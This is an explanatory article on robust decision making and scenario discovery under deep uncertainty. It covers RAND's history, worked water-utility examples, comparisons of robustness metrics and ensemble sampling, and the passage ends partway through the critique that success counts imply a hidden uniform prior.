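# Robust decision making and scenario discovery: finding the conditions under which a strategy fails

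## What robust decision making is and where it came from

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing among plans when the people involved cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California, began developing it in the early 1990s. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of computer-simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use those conditions to design a better plan. Many of the method's applications have been in water planning and adaptation to climate change.

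The situation RDM is meant for has a name, deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the model that links actions and other driving forces to outcomes;
2. the probabilities of the model's uncertain inputs;
3. how to value the outcomes.

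Any one of these is enough for deep uncertainty, and disagreement counts as much as ignorance. Two experts with confident but incompatible forecasts leave a decision maker in deep uncertainty, even though neither expert feels uncertain. Some later definitions are narrower. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) mentions the model and the likelihoods but leaves out the values.

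A car insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk. It does not know which customers will crash this year, but it can estimate how many will from decades of claims, and it measures the damage in money. It can therefore multiply probabilities by losses to set a premium. The 2013 RAND brief acknowledges that such methods work well where predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. A water utility planning for 2050 has a harder problem because climate models disagree about rainfall, nobody has a record of how often similar towns double in size, and farmers and anglers value water left in the river differently.

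### A quarrel over combat simulations

In the early 1980s RAND was investing heavily in computer simulations of military campaigns, which were meant to guide decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations saw a chance to test them, since everyone knew what forces each side would bring and there were about two months in which to run the models. They asked the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

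The question was fair, and a good answer took about ten years. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, published by Hodges in 1991, supplied part of it. Hodges, who was himself at RAND, thought the central combat models were almost entirely unvalidated, and he agreed with the sceptics that a bad model gives its user insight only into the model itself. But he found that such a model can still be useful. One of his examples is JANUS, a combat simulation in which a new weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. Real combat is harsher, so if an exotic weapon disappoints even in JANUS, an army has a decent reason to reject it. If the weapon does well, the army has learned very little. The model is false, but analysts know in which direction it errs, and that is enough to support some conclusions.

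The other part came from Steven Bankes, a RAND computer scientist. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) tells a fable in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation that leaves nothing out. It grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of input parameters, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics find that small changes to some inputs swing the outcome. The project eventually fails because of its size and complexity, and work on a successor begins immediately.

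Bankes thought the model builders had borrowed their habits from engineering and physics. Very large models succeed in those fields (he mentions digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions) because experimenters can check the predictions. Nobody can run the experiments needed to check a combat model of World War III, and adding detail does not make up for their absence. He concluded that if no single model can be shown to be correct, there is no reason to use only one.

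In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes gave the distinction between consolidative and exploratory models its lasting form. A consolidative model combines the known facts into one package that, once validated, can stand in for the real system. An exploratory model can't be used that way. Each run shows how the world would behave if one set of guesses were right, and the analyst makes many runs to see how the consequences change with the guesses. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps in working through the details of an argument but is not in itself a reason to believe it.

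This does not fully answer the sceptics. Somebody still has to judge which guesses are plausible enough to run, and a plan that survives every run could fail for a reason that none of them included. With exploratory modelling, though, the analyst asks what holds across all the runs rather than which one is true.

A different RAND group developed a similar approach without simulations. It was helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise in planning doctrine up to thirty years ahead, and extrapolating trends was not working well. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the existing plan and listing its underlying assumptions. They define an assumption as an assertion about the future on which the plan rests, and consider it important if its negation would force significant changes to the plan. Later RAND writers call such assumptions load-bearing.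 The planners then ask which of these could fail within the planning period.

Suppose a town's water plan assumes that the neighbouring county will go on selling it water. This assumption is load-bearing, meaning that the plan depends on it, and it is also vulnerable because the contract comes up for renewal. Dewar and colleagues would have the town pick a signpost, an event or threshold that warns of trouble, such as the county's own reserves dropping below some level. The town would also consider shaping actions, which make failure less likely (sign a longer contract), and hedging actions, which prepare for failure anyway (keep the old well in working order). In Assumption-Based Planning, people find the weak points by reading documents, interviewing and thinking, whereas RDM uses a computer for much of that search.

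Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s they were working separately on two problems that defied forecasting, climate change and eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies, while Bankes was working on imperfect models. Their joint 2003 book described the resulting approach in detail and tested it on global sustainable development. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) traces the approach to decision analysis, Assumption-Based Planning, scenario planning and exploratory modelling.

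### Assumptions first, or decisions first

Standard decision analysis starts with probabilities. If a strategy yields value u₁ in one future, u₂ in another and so on, and the futures have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then the strategy's expected value is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, and the best strategy is the one with the largest sum. Everyone has to accept the probabilities before anyone can rank the options, which is why writers on robust decision making call the procedure "agree on assumptions" or "predict then act".

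Under deep uncertainty, planning based on a forecast tends to go wrong in one of two ways, according to a 2013 brief by Lempert and colleagues. Either the parties argue about projections and never get to solutions, or they settle on a forecast and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. Opponents of a plan can also attack its forecast without engaging with the plan itself. *Agreeing on robust decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, adds that groups with different priorities already find investment decisions hard, and that deep uncertainty casts doubt on every supposedly optimal answer.

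"Agree on decisions" reverses the usual order. The parties propose one or more plans, and analysts stress-test them over many futures. The parties discuss likelihoods only after that, and only for the conditions that turned out to matter. They ask what someone would have to believe to switch from option A to option B. People who could never agree on a forecast can sometimes agree on the answer to that question.

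### The five steps, with an invented water utility

An imaginary town uses 100 units of water a year, all from a river that yields 100. The utility proposes a recycling plant that should add 20 units by 2050. Real studies use simulation models and far more futures, but this example is small enough to check by hand.

In the first step, framing, the parties list what they want, what they can do and what they do not know, and the analysts connect these in a model. In RDM studies, analysts usually sort the results of this step into four categories, abbreviated XLRM.

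| Letter | Meaning | In the invented town |
|---|---|---|
| X | Exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision makers' control | Demand in 2050 (100, 110 or 125 units); river yield (100, 90 or 80); plant output (20 or 16) |
| L | Policy levers: actions open to them | Build the recycling plant; build a pipeline that adds 20 units |
| R | Relationships: the model linking actions and uncertainties to results | Supply = river + plant + pipeline; shortfall = demand − supply |
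| M | Measures: how they judge the results | Shortfall as a share of demand; cost |

The utility also sets a performance threshold. It can manage a shortfall of up to a tenth of demand by restricting garden watering, so it counts any larger shortfall as failure.

In step 2 the analysts run the strategy in every future. Three levels of demand, three of river yield and two of plant output make 18 futures. With demand at 125, the river at 90 and the plant at 20, supply is 110 and the shortfall is 15, or 12 per cent of demand, which counts as a failure. With demand at 110, the river at 80 and the same plant output, the shortfall is 10, or about 9 per cent, which the town can tolerate. The analysts record all 18 results in a database. The strategy succeeds in 13 futures and fails in five.

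Step 3 is the vulnerability analysis, the search for what the failures have in common. Four of the five have demand of 125 and a river yield of 90 or less. The strategy fails in every future that meets both conditions, whether the plant delivers 20 units or 16, so if the utility's board has spent months debating the plant's output, it has mostly focused on the wrong input. RDM calls a region like this a scenario, and the board might label it "crowded and dry". The fifth failure falls outside it, with demand at 110, the river at 80 and a weak plant. With thirty uncertain inputs and thousands of runs, nobody could spot such a region by eye, so analysts use algorithms such as PRIM, which closes in on the failing futures by trimming the ranges of the inputs a little at a time.

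Step 4 is to set out the trade-offs. Building the pipeline now for $150 million prevents all five failures, but the town doesn't need it in the other 13 futures. Suppose a crowded and dry 2050 without the pipeline would cost the town $600 million. Leaving the oddity aside, the pipeline then pays for itself on average if the chance of a crowded and dry 2050 is above 150/600, or 25 per cent. One board member puts that chance at 10 per cent and another at 40. They still disagree, but only about this number, and the pipeline pays for itself on average under the second member's estimate but not the first's.

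In step 5 the parties look for a new strategy that does better against the vulnerability. Here the utility could buy the land and permits now for $10 million, and build the pipeline only if demand passes 115 while the river's yield is below 95. If the pipeline can be finished in time, the average costs on top of the plant, in millions of dollars, come out like this:

| Strategy | Chance of crowded and dry: 10% | Chance of crowded and dry: 40% |
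|---|---|---|
| Plant only | 60 | 240 |
| Plant, and pipeline now | 150 | 150 |
| Plant, and permits now, pipeline if triggered | 25 | 70 |

Both board members should prefer the last row, and neither has had to change her mind about the climate. Strategies that adapt in this way are very common in RDM studies, largely for this reason. The new strategy then goes back to step 2 to be tested, for example against the possibility that the pipeline takes fifteen years to build. The 2013 brief shows the process as a four-step cycle in which new strategies lead back to the framing. Later descriptions make new strategies a fifth step, but in practice people move back and forth between steps.

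The example is designed to come out well. Even so, none of its 18 futures has the river losing 40 per cent of its flow, so analysing them will not reveal that possibility. Lempert and colleagues hope for an ensemble wide enough that at least one member comes close to what really happens, and they recommend hundreds to millions of cases, as diverse as possible. This is sensible advice, but it does not guarantee that the ensemble will include such a case. Failing in five of the 18 futures also does not mean a 28 per cent chance of failure, because the futures may not be equally likely.

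### One method in a family, and what it is for

RDM is one of a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Another, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, puts more emphasis on monitoring and on when to change course. DMDU researchers have held annual meetings since 2013 and now have their own society. The two abbreviations often appear together, but a study that uses DMDU has not necessarily used RDM.

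In RDM, the discussion around the computer runs matters as much as the runs themselves. RDM follows what the US National Research Council calls deliberation with analysis, in which the parties discuss their aims, analysts produce relevant information, and the parties then revisit both their aims and the options. After step 4, for example, the town's anglers might ask for the flow left in the river to count as a measure. That would change the M row of the table and perhaps the list of failures, so the analysts would run everything again. Lempert and colleagues divide the work between people and computers according to their strengths. People notice patterns and think up plans but also overlook inconvenient facts, so the computer searches the futures for counterexamples to their beliefs.

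Bankes argued in 1992 that models are decision aids, not decision makers, and RDM follows that principle. An RDM study describes the conditions under which a plan fails, along with a few alternatives and what each would cost. The town's board could read the study and still vote to build the pipeline at once, because its members would rather pay more than depend on a future board to act on the trigger.

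## How a strategy is judged to have failed

The invented water utility counted a shortfall above 10 per cent of demand as failure, and by that standard its recycling plant failed in five of 18 futures. If the board decided it could stretch the watering restrictions a little and raised the threshold to 13 per cent, two of those futures, with shortfalls of 12 and 12.7 per cent, would count as successes without any change to the model or a new run. The conditions for failure would also change. The town would now get through one of the four "crowded and dry" futures, the one with the river at 90 and the plant at its full 20 units, so the plant's output would matter after all.

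Some thresholds exist before the analysis begins, such as a regulator's reliability standard, a fixed budget, or a rule that benefits must exceed costs. Others have to come from the parties to the decision. In *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a dissertation on the Colorado River, Bonham (2023) assumed that water users would accept yearly cuts in deliveries only up to the largest that existing agreements allowed. That is a reasonable guess, though people who accept a cut once may not accept it every year.

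Decision theorists had ways of choosing without probabilities, and mostly without thresholds, long before RDM existed. RDM analysts have borrowed from them heavily.

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

The example below compares three strategies, A, B and C, across five futures. Each entry is a result for which higher is better, such as the percentage of a region's water demand that the strategy meets, with the regret in brackets.

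| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (10) | 85 (0) | 80 (0) | 70 (0) | 10 (35) |
| B | 65 (35) | 65 (20) | 60 (20) | 60 (10) | 45 (0) |
| C | 100 (0) | 60 (25) | 55 (25) | 50 (20) | 30 (15) |

Here uᵢⱼ is the result of strategy i in future j, and n is the number of futures. The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule chooses the strategy whose worst result is highest: maxᵢ minⱼ uᵢⱼ. The worst results are 10, 45 and 30, so maximin picks B.

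The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule also counts the best case. It scores a strategy as α·maxⱼ uᵢⱼ + (1 − α)·minⱼ uᵢⱼ, where α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. B scores 45 + 20α and C scores 30 + 70α, so the rule switches from B to C when α rises above 0.3. A never wins, because its strength is in the middle futures and the rule uses only each strategy's best and worst scores.

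Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every future as equally likely and takes the average, (1/n) Σⱼ uᵢⱼ. A averages 67, while B and C both average 59.

Leonard Savage proposed comparing strategies by regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a future and the best that any available strategy achieves there: rᵢⱼ = maxₖ uₖⱼ − uᵢⱼ. In future 1 the best result is C's 100, so A's regret is 10 and B's is 35. Under Savage's rule, minimax regret, the preferred strategy is the one whose largest regret is smallest, minᵢ maxⱼ rᵢⱼ. The largest regrets are 35 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, so C is the minimax regret choice.

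A strategy's regret depends on which other strategies it is compared with. If B is removed, the best available result in future 5 falls from 45 to 30, A's largest regret drops to 20, and A replaces C as the minimax-regret choice. Including B changes the choice from A to C, although B itself is never chosen. This matters in RDM because analysts keep adding new strategies, and each addition can reorder the old ones. A participant who disliked A could in principle propose B just to keep A from being chosen.

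Under Martin Starr's domain criterion, as RDM writers usually describe it, the preferred strategy is the one that performs best in the largest number of futures. Here A is best in three futures, and B and C are best in one each. The criterion ignores the size of the margin, so a one-point win counts as much as a fifty-point win.

### Thresholds on results and on regret

The measures most common in RDM studies soften Starr's rule. A strategy doesn't have to be the best in a future to pass there; it has to be good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. With a performance threshold t, the strategy's score is

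Sᵢ = (number of futures j with uᵢⱼ ≥ t) / n.

At a threshold of 65, A passes in four futures, B in two and C in one, so A ranks first. At a threshold of 40, the counts are four, five and four, so B ranks first. The same formula applies to regret if it counts the futures in which rᵢⱼ is at or below some limit. Well before RDM, Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982) used a version of this in *Robustness of Water Resources Systems*, defining robustness as the likelihood that a project's actual cost stays within a set proportion of the lowest possible cost, which is the cost of a system designed for the conditions that occur.

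All of these measures, applied to the same fifteen numbers, give the following.

| Measure | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst result | 10 | 45 | 30 | B |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 50 | 55 | 65 | C |
| Laplace: average | 67 | 59 | 59 | A |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 35 | 35 | 25 | C |
| Starr: futures in which it is best | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Futures with result at least 65 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
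| Futures with result at least 40 | 4 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Futures with regret at most 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Futures with regret at most 25 | 4 | 4 | 5 | C |

Whether to put the threshold on the result or on the regret depends on the decision. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) uses a city's water supply as an example. A threshold on the result suits a city that is worried about running out, because it has a hard requirement to meet. Regret on the cost is the better guide if the worry is spending too much on reservoirs that turn out not to be needed. Using regret also avoids counting a strategy as failed just because no strategy works in that future. A threshold of 65 can't separate the three strategies in future 5, because none of them reaches it, but their regrets differ a good deal. However, a strategy with low regret can still give an unacceptable result. B has zero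 regret in future 5 and leaves more than half the demand unmet.

Terminology varies between studies. McPhail and colleagues use "Starr's domain criterion" to mean the share of futures in which a strategy meets a threshold, which is different from counting the futures in which it performs best. Some RDM studies apply the criterion to sets of probability distributions instead of futures.

Two other kinds of measure appear in the literature. Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best-guess future and scores a strategy by the largest distance α from it within which the strategy meets its threshold in every future. McPhail and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it tests only futures close to one expected future, and under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on that future. The second kind measures spread. One example, undesirable deviations, adds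 up how far a strategy's poorer results fall below its own median. Lower scores are better, so B wins with 15, against 30 for C and 80 for A. The measure ignores how good the results are overall, so a strategy that met only 5 per cent of demand in every future would get the best possible score, zero.

### Low regret in many futures, or the smallest worst regret

RDM analysts have sometimes used minimax regret, but more often they look for strategies whose regret stays low across many futures. One reason is that the minimax regret choice can depend on a single future. If future 5 is removed from the table, the largest regrets become 10, 35 and 25, and the choice changes from C to A. Maximin also switches to A. An RDM ensemble is deliberately wide, and its most extreme futures depend on where the analysts happened to set the limits of the ranges, so those limits determine the choice under a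 rule based only on the worst case.

The other reason is that the strategy with the smallest worst regret may be mediocre in nearly every future. C is never more than 25 points behind the best strategy, but it is at least 15 points behind in four of the five futures. A is within 10 points of the best in four of the five. Most water boards choosing between the two would at least want to consider A.

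Counting the futures in which a strategy passes a threshold ignores how badly it fails in the others. Suppose A's result in future 5 were 0 instead of 10, so that no water arrives at all. A would still pass the threshold of 65 in four futures out of five. B's 60 in future 3 misses by 5 points and A's 0 misses by 65, yet each counts as one failure. A limit on regret has the same defect, since any regret above the limit counts once. Averages do better only if the scale goes low enough to reflect a disaster. With A's result in future 5 at 0, its average is 65 and Laplace's rule still picks it. If the parties agree that a total loss is worth −100 on this scale, A's average falls to 45 and it drops to last place, although it still passes in four futures.

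This may not matter much for a town's garden watering, but it matters a great deal when one of the failures is a collapsed dam, or a threat that could settle whether humanity has any future at all, as the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) put it. Many people would describe advanced AI that way.

One remedy is to add a floor that a strategy may not fall below in any future. If the threshold stays at 65 and the floor is 25, A is eliminated and B beats C by two passes to one. This is an improvement because it separates a narrow miss from a disastrous one, but it gives the parties a second line to argue about. With a floor of 5, A survives and wins, while with a floor of 50 no strategy survives, because all three fall below it in future 5. A floor is again a worst-case rule, so the wider the ensemble, the more likely it is that some future eliminates every strategy. In a study of water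 supply for southern Adelaide in Australia, McPhail and colleagues found that many of the candidate plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future. Any floor above zero would have eliminated all of those plans.

Analysts could let a strategy fall below the floor in a small share of futures, say one in a hundred. They would then have to explain why that share is tolerable, which is hard to do without some judgment of how likely those futures are. The test would also still count falling slightly below the floor the same as falling far below it, which is harmless only where no outcome below the floor is worse than another.

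Another reply is to report several measures side by side and let the parties see where the measures disagree. In the table of nine measures, A comes first four times, C three times and B twice. These counts don't settle which strategy is best, since anyone could add another threshold between 61 and 65 and give A a fifth win. The table is useful because it shows which results cause the disagreement. The case for A rests on futures 1 to 4 and the case against it on future 5, so the parties know what to discuss next. But they may also pick whichever measure favours the strategy they already wanted.

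### How often the measures disagree on real systems

The three strategies above are invented examples, designed so that the measures rank them differently. If the usual measures rank real strategies in nearly the same order, the choice of measure matters little.

McPhail and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They broke each measure into three operations. The analyst first either keeps the results as they are, converts them to regrets or marks them as pass or fail. The analyst then selects which futures to use, such as the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the results for those futures, for instance by averaging. The study described eleven measures this way and compared ten of them two at a time, recording the percentage of strategy pairs that both measures ranked in the same order. Identical rankings score 100 per cent, reversed rankings score zero, and unrelated rankings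 would score about 50.

The three systems studied were Adelaide's water supply, Lake Como in Italy and the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. The Adelaide study tested 72 strategies in 125 futures and measured the share of years in which supply met demand. The strategies added desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes. The Lake Como study tested 19 rules for releasing water in 28 climate futures, with one measure of flooding and one of irrigation. Preventing floods conflicts with supplying irrigation because the city of Como wants room for floodwater, while farmers want a full lake in early summer. The Waas study tested 11 strategies in 3,000 futures and measured flood damage and casualties.

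| Pair of measures | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and Laplace | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and maximax (best case only) | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

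Minimax regret and the plain average agree far more than their definitions suggest. Maximin also agrees with minimax regret, except in Adelaide, where so many plans scored zero in their worst future that maximin ranked them equal. The 6 per cent agreement for Como's irrigation means the ranking is almost completely reversed. McPhail and colleagues attribute this to climate projections that lower summer water unevenly, which gives the results a long tail of bad outcomes. The undesirable deviations measure is probably part of the reason too, because it gives a good score to a rule that performs consistently badly.

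Two measures can rank most pairs of strategies the same way and still disagree on which strategy is best. The 72 Adelaide strategies make 2,556 pairs, so disagreement on 5 per cent of them amounts to about 128 pairs, any of which could include the top strategy. With only 11 strategies, as on the Waas, a score of 98 per cent means that the measures rank a single pair differently. The comparison also leaves out the measure that RDM analysts use most, the share of futures that pass a threshold, so it doesn't show how often that measure would agree with the others.

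According to McPhail and colleagues, Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) had already used the Como rules and futures to compare maximin, maximax, Hurwicz, minimax regret and Laplace, and warned that a measure that doesn't fit the decision maker's attitude to risk can make the system look worse than it is. However, McPhail and colleagues also report that Lempert and Collins (2007) got similar results from an optimal expected-value strategy, a precautionary strategy and a regret-based RDM strategy.

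Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) compared two measures of regret with two that use thresholds in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, a study of four neighbouring water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Each strategy set the levels at which the utilities would restrict water use, buy water from one another, put revenue aside for droughts or take out insurance. The two regret measures tended to agree, but the choice of measure could lead to substantially different strategies.

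Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, a set of slides on the same work, list the utilities' three stated requirements: reliability above 99 per cent, drought restrictions in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 per cent. Of the four measures, only the one that applied several thresholds at once chose a strategy that met all three. That measure had an advantage, because it was the only one with the utilities' kind of requirement built into it. Still, the result shows that a general-purpose measure can pass over a strategy that meets all the parties' requirements. Herman and colleagues therefore recommend taking care over how one asks the parties for their requirements.

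The measure also affects how many futures an analysis needs. In *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis*, Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2024) tested 463 policies for operating Lake Mead in 500 futures. They ranked the policies by the share of futures that met a threshold and by 90th-percentile regret, the level that a policy's regret exceeds in only a tenth of futures. They applied each measure to three outcomes: how often the lake was too low, how long shortages lasted and how large the biggest shortage was. They then repeated the rankings with 270 smaller ensembles of 50 to 450 futures.

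The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs (with an adjustment for ties). It counted a small ensemble as accurate if its ranking had a tau of at least 0.975 with the ranking from all 500 futures. Some smaller ensembles passed, but the number of futures required varied with the measure. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.975 means that nearly 99 per cent of pairs are in the same order. The 95 per cent agreement between regret and the average in Adelaide falls short of that standard, so changing the measure can change a ranking more than dropping some of the futures does.

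Using the 90th percentile prevents a single extreme future from determining the score. It also means that the score does not depend on how badly a strategy does in the worst 50 of the 500 futures. This made little difference in the systems McPhail and colleagues studied, where they found 96 to 98 per cent agreement between this measure and minimax regret. It would matter for a strategy like A, which does well in nearly every future but is ruinous in one in twenty.

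Bonham's dissertation also tests the remedy of looking at many measures. It includes a web tool for the 463 policies in which users can calculate more than 50 measures, change the thresholds and immediately see which policies drop out. Bonham started with measures recommended by earlier Colorado River studies and added others after seeing the results. The added measures showed that some policies that scored well on the original measures did badly on worst-case shortages, and Bonham ended with a list of seven policies. This was one analyst's demonstration, without negotiators, and it depended on the analyst thinking to check worst-case shortages.

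## How the futures are chosen, and whether counting them hides a probability

RDM analysts most often score a strategy by the share of futures in which it passes. They choose the futures before they test anything, and a different set would give the same strategy a different score.

### Building an ensemble

Analysts first give each uncertain input a range, taking the limits from historical records, published estimates or the people who will live with the decision. These sources often disagree. *Understanding Uncertainties in Future Colorado River Streamflow* (Werner, Webb and colleagues, 2014) examines studies that all projected lower flow by mid-century, but by amounts ranging from less than 10 per cent to 45 per cent.

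Limits based on a historical record can also be too narrow. Researchers at Utah State University (2020) warned that planners who test Colorado River plans against the flows of 1988 to 2018 may not be preparing for severe enough droughts, even though that period includes much of the recent drought. Tree rings suggest that from 1576 to 1600 the river averaged 11.76 million acre-feet a year, 3 million below its long-term mean (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres).

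Once the analysts have set the ranges, they need combinations of input values. The invented town's 18 futures came from a factorial design, which uses every possible combination of the listed values. *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* (2018) draws on a factorial set of 33,750 runs of GCAM, a global model of energy, land use and climate. Each new input multiplies the number of runs, so thirty inputs with only two values each would need 2³⁰ runs, just over a billion.

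Most analysts therefore run a sample. The simplest method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws each input's value at random from its range, but small random samples leave gaps. Five random values for the town's demand would land one in each fifth of the range only about 4 per cent of the time. Latin hypercube sampling avoids such gaps in each input's range. To get n futures, the analyst cuts every input's range into n equal slices, draws one value from each slice, then shuffles each input's values and combines them across inputs. Here are five futures for the town, with demand between 100 and 125 and river yield between 80 and 100. The recycling plant delivers its full 20 units, and a shortfall above 10 per cent of demand counts as failure.

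| Future | Demand | River yield | Supply with plant | Shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 90 | 110 | none | pass |
| 2 | 107 | 98 | 118 | none | pass |
| 3 | 114 | 82 | 102 | 10.5% | fail |
| 4 | 118 | 94 | 114 | 3.4% | pass |
| 5 | 121 | 86 | 106 | 12.4% | fail |

Each column of inputs has exactly one value in every fifth of its range, but the method does not guarantee the same coverage for combinations of inputs. Dividing both ranges into fifths makes 25 cells, and five futures can occupy only five of them.

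The plan fails in 40 per cent of these five futures. In the earlier factorial design it failed in two of the nine futures with the plant at full output, or 22 per cent. In a very large Latin hypercube sample it would fail in about 17 per cent. The town, the plan and the ranges are the same in all three cases. The factorial design overstates the share because it puts most of its futures at the edges of the ranges, including the corner where the plan fails. Five futures are too few to estimate the share reliably.

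The number of futures analysts need depends on what they want to learn. If they draw n futures at random and the plan fails in a share p of the sampled space, the standard error of their estimate of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 50 per cent, that is 2.2 percentage points with 500 futures and 0.7 points with 5,000. If they want to find a rare failure whose conditions fill 1 per cent of the sampled space, 100 random futures have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and 500 have a chance below 1 per cent.

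People sometimes disagree about a model's equations as well as its inputs. Climate models built by different groups project different climates from the same emissions. Analysts can treat the choice of model as one more input, but they must then decide how many runs each model gets. If four models get 250 runs each, half the runs could come from two models that share most of their code. How analysts treat the choice of model can also affect the policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, conclude that seeking robustness to the uncertainties in climate-economy models leads to faster emission cuts.

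Some analysts choose futures for variety instead of even spacing. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* describes a way to find the small set of futures that differ most from one another. An early RDM study applied a similar idea on a much larger scale.

### Carrots and sticks

Economists generally agree that an ideal climate policy would include an economy-wide carbon price, such as a carbon tax. They agree less about whether governments should also subsidise clean technologies. Subsidies are popular, but their record is mixed, and people's views on them tend to follow their views on the role of government. In 2000 Robalino and Lempert published a study of the conditions under which subsidies, which they called carrots, are worth adding to taxes, which they called sticks.

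Their answer depended on coordination failures, which standard economic models represent poorly. A new energy technology may get cheaper only after many firms have adopted it, and firms may hold back until others have shown that it works. Robalino and Lempert therefore used an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision makers. Each agent represented a producer that needed energy and chose in each period between a high-emission technology such as coal, a lower-emission one such as gas, and a non-emitting one such as solar. Agents chose according to the cost and performance they expected from each technology. They could learn from their own experience or by asking other agents who had used a technology, so each adoption produced information that could lead to more. The simulation also included a simple model of economic growth and climate damage.

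The model had 30 uncertain inputs. They covered the cost and performance of the technologies, the agents' preferences, the way information spread, the drag of taxes and subsidies on growth, and the harm done by climate change. The researchers limited the possible combinations in several ways:

- the agents had to behave as economic theory says adopters of new technology behave;
- each input had to stay within a range drawn from published estimates;
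- the model had to reproduce economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000;
- no technology could spread faster in the future than the fastest had spread in the past.

A vast number of combinations still qualified, so the researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best candidates from a batch and mixes and alters their values to make new ones. The best candidates were those that made the whole set more diverse. This produced an ensemble of 1,611 futures. All of them matched the same fifty years of history, yet their projected emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the past evidently did little to narrow the projections. The constraints may also have excluded something important, since none of the futures could include a technology that spread at record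 speed.

Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and taxes with subsidies. The tax started at a set rate and rose by a fixed percentage each year, but never faster than the estimated social cost of carbon (the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions). In a recession, it fell back to its starting rate. The subsidy cut the price of a clean technology to a fixed percentage of its normal cost. It ended for good once the technology reached a set market share, or if it had not reached a lower share after a set number of years. The researchers tuned the tax and subsidy rules to do best in a single future with average values for all 30 inputs, and found that this shortcut made little difference to the results.

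The researchers ran every strategy in every future and calculated its regret as a loss in the present value of world economic output. Taxes alone and the combined strategy consistently did better than no action or subsidies alone, so they concentrated on the first two. They then identified the five inputs most closely tied to mid-century emissions. Four of these governed coordination failures: how quickly costs fell with adoption, how quickly agents learned from one another, how much the agents disliked risk, and how they weighed price against performance. The fifth was the damage from climate change. Finally, they compared the two strategies' regrets for each of the ten pairs of these inputs.

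All ten comparisons gave much the same result. The combined strategy had lower and less variable regret, except where coordination failures were minor, climate damage was small, or both. When taxes alone did better, they did only slightly better, whereas the combined strategy was often well ahead in the other cases.

The comparisons covered only a handful of the 30 inputs, so the researchers used a second genetic algorithm to search the others for counterexamples. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is evidence, but its strength depends on how well the algorithm searched, and the algorithm could only search within the model. The researchers also did not examine how one legislature could make the next one follow the rules.

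The argument never relied on the percentage of the 1,611 futures in which a strategy won. That percentage would have been hard to interpret, because the algorithm had picked those futures for being unlike one another. *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems* (Lempert 2002) describes the general approach as inductive reasoning over large ensembles of computational experiments, which doesn't require treating the experiments as equally likely futures. But RDM analysts often report such percentages, and critics have a serious objection to ranking strategies by them.

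### The hidden probability

The objection goes as follows.

1. Analysts rank strategies by the share of futures in which each succeeds.
2. That share is also the probability of success for someone who considers every future in the ensemble equally likely.
3. The choice of ranges and sampling method determines which futures are in the ensemble. Different choices give different shares and can change the ranking.
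4. The parties never agreed to treat the futures as equally likely. The analysts turned to RDM because the parties could not agree on any probabilities.

The ranking therefore depends on a probability distribution that nobody has stated or defended. A distribution held before seeing new evidence is called a prior. In the usual form of Latin hypercube sampling, the hidden prior is uniform, meaning that all values within each input's range are equally likely, and the inputs are assumed to be independent.

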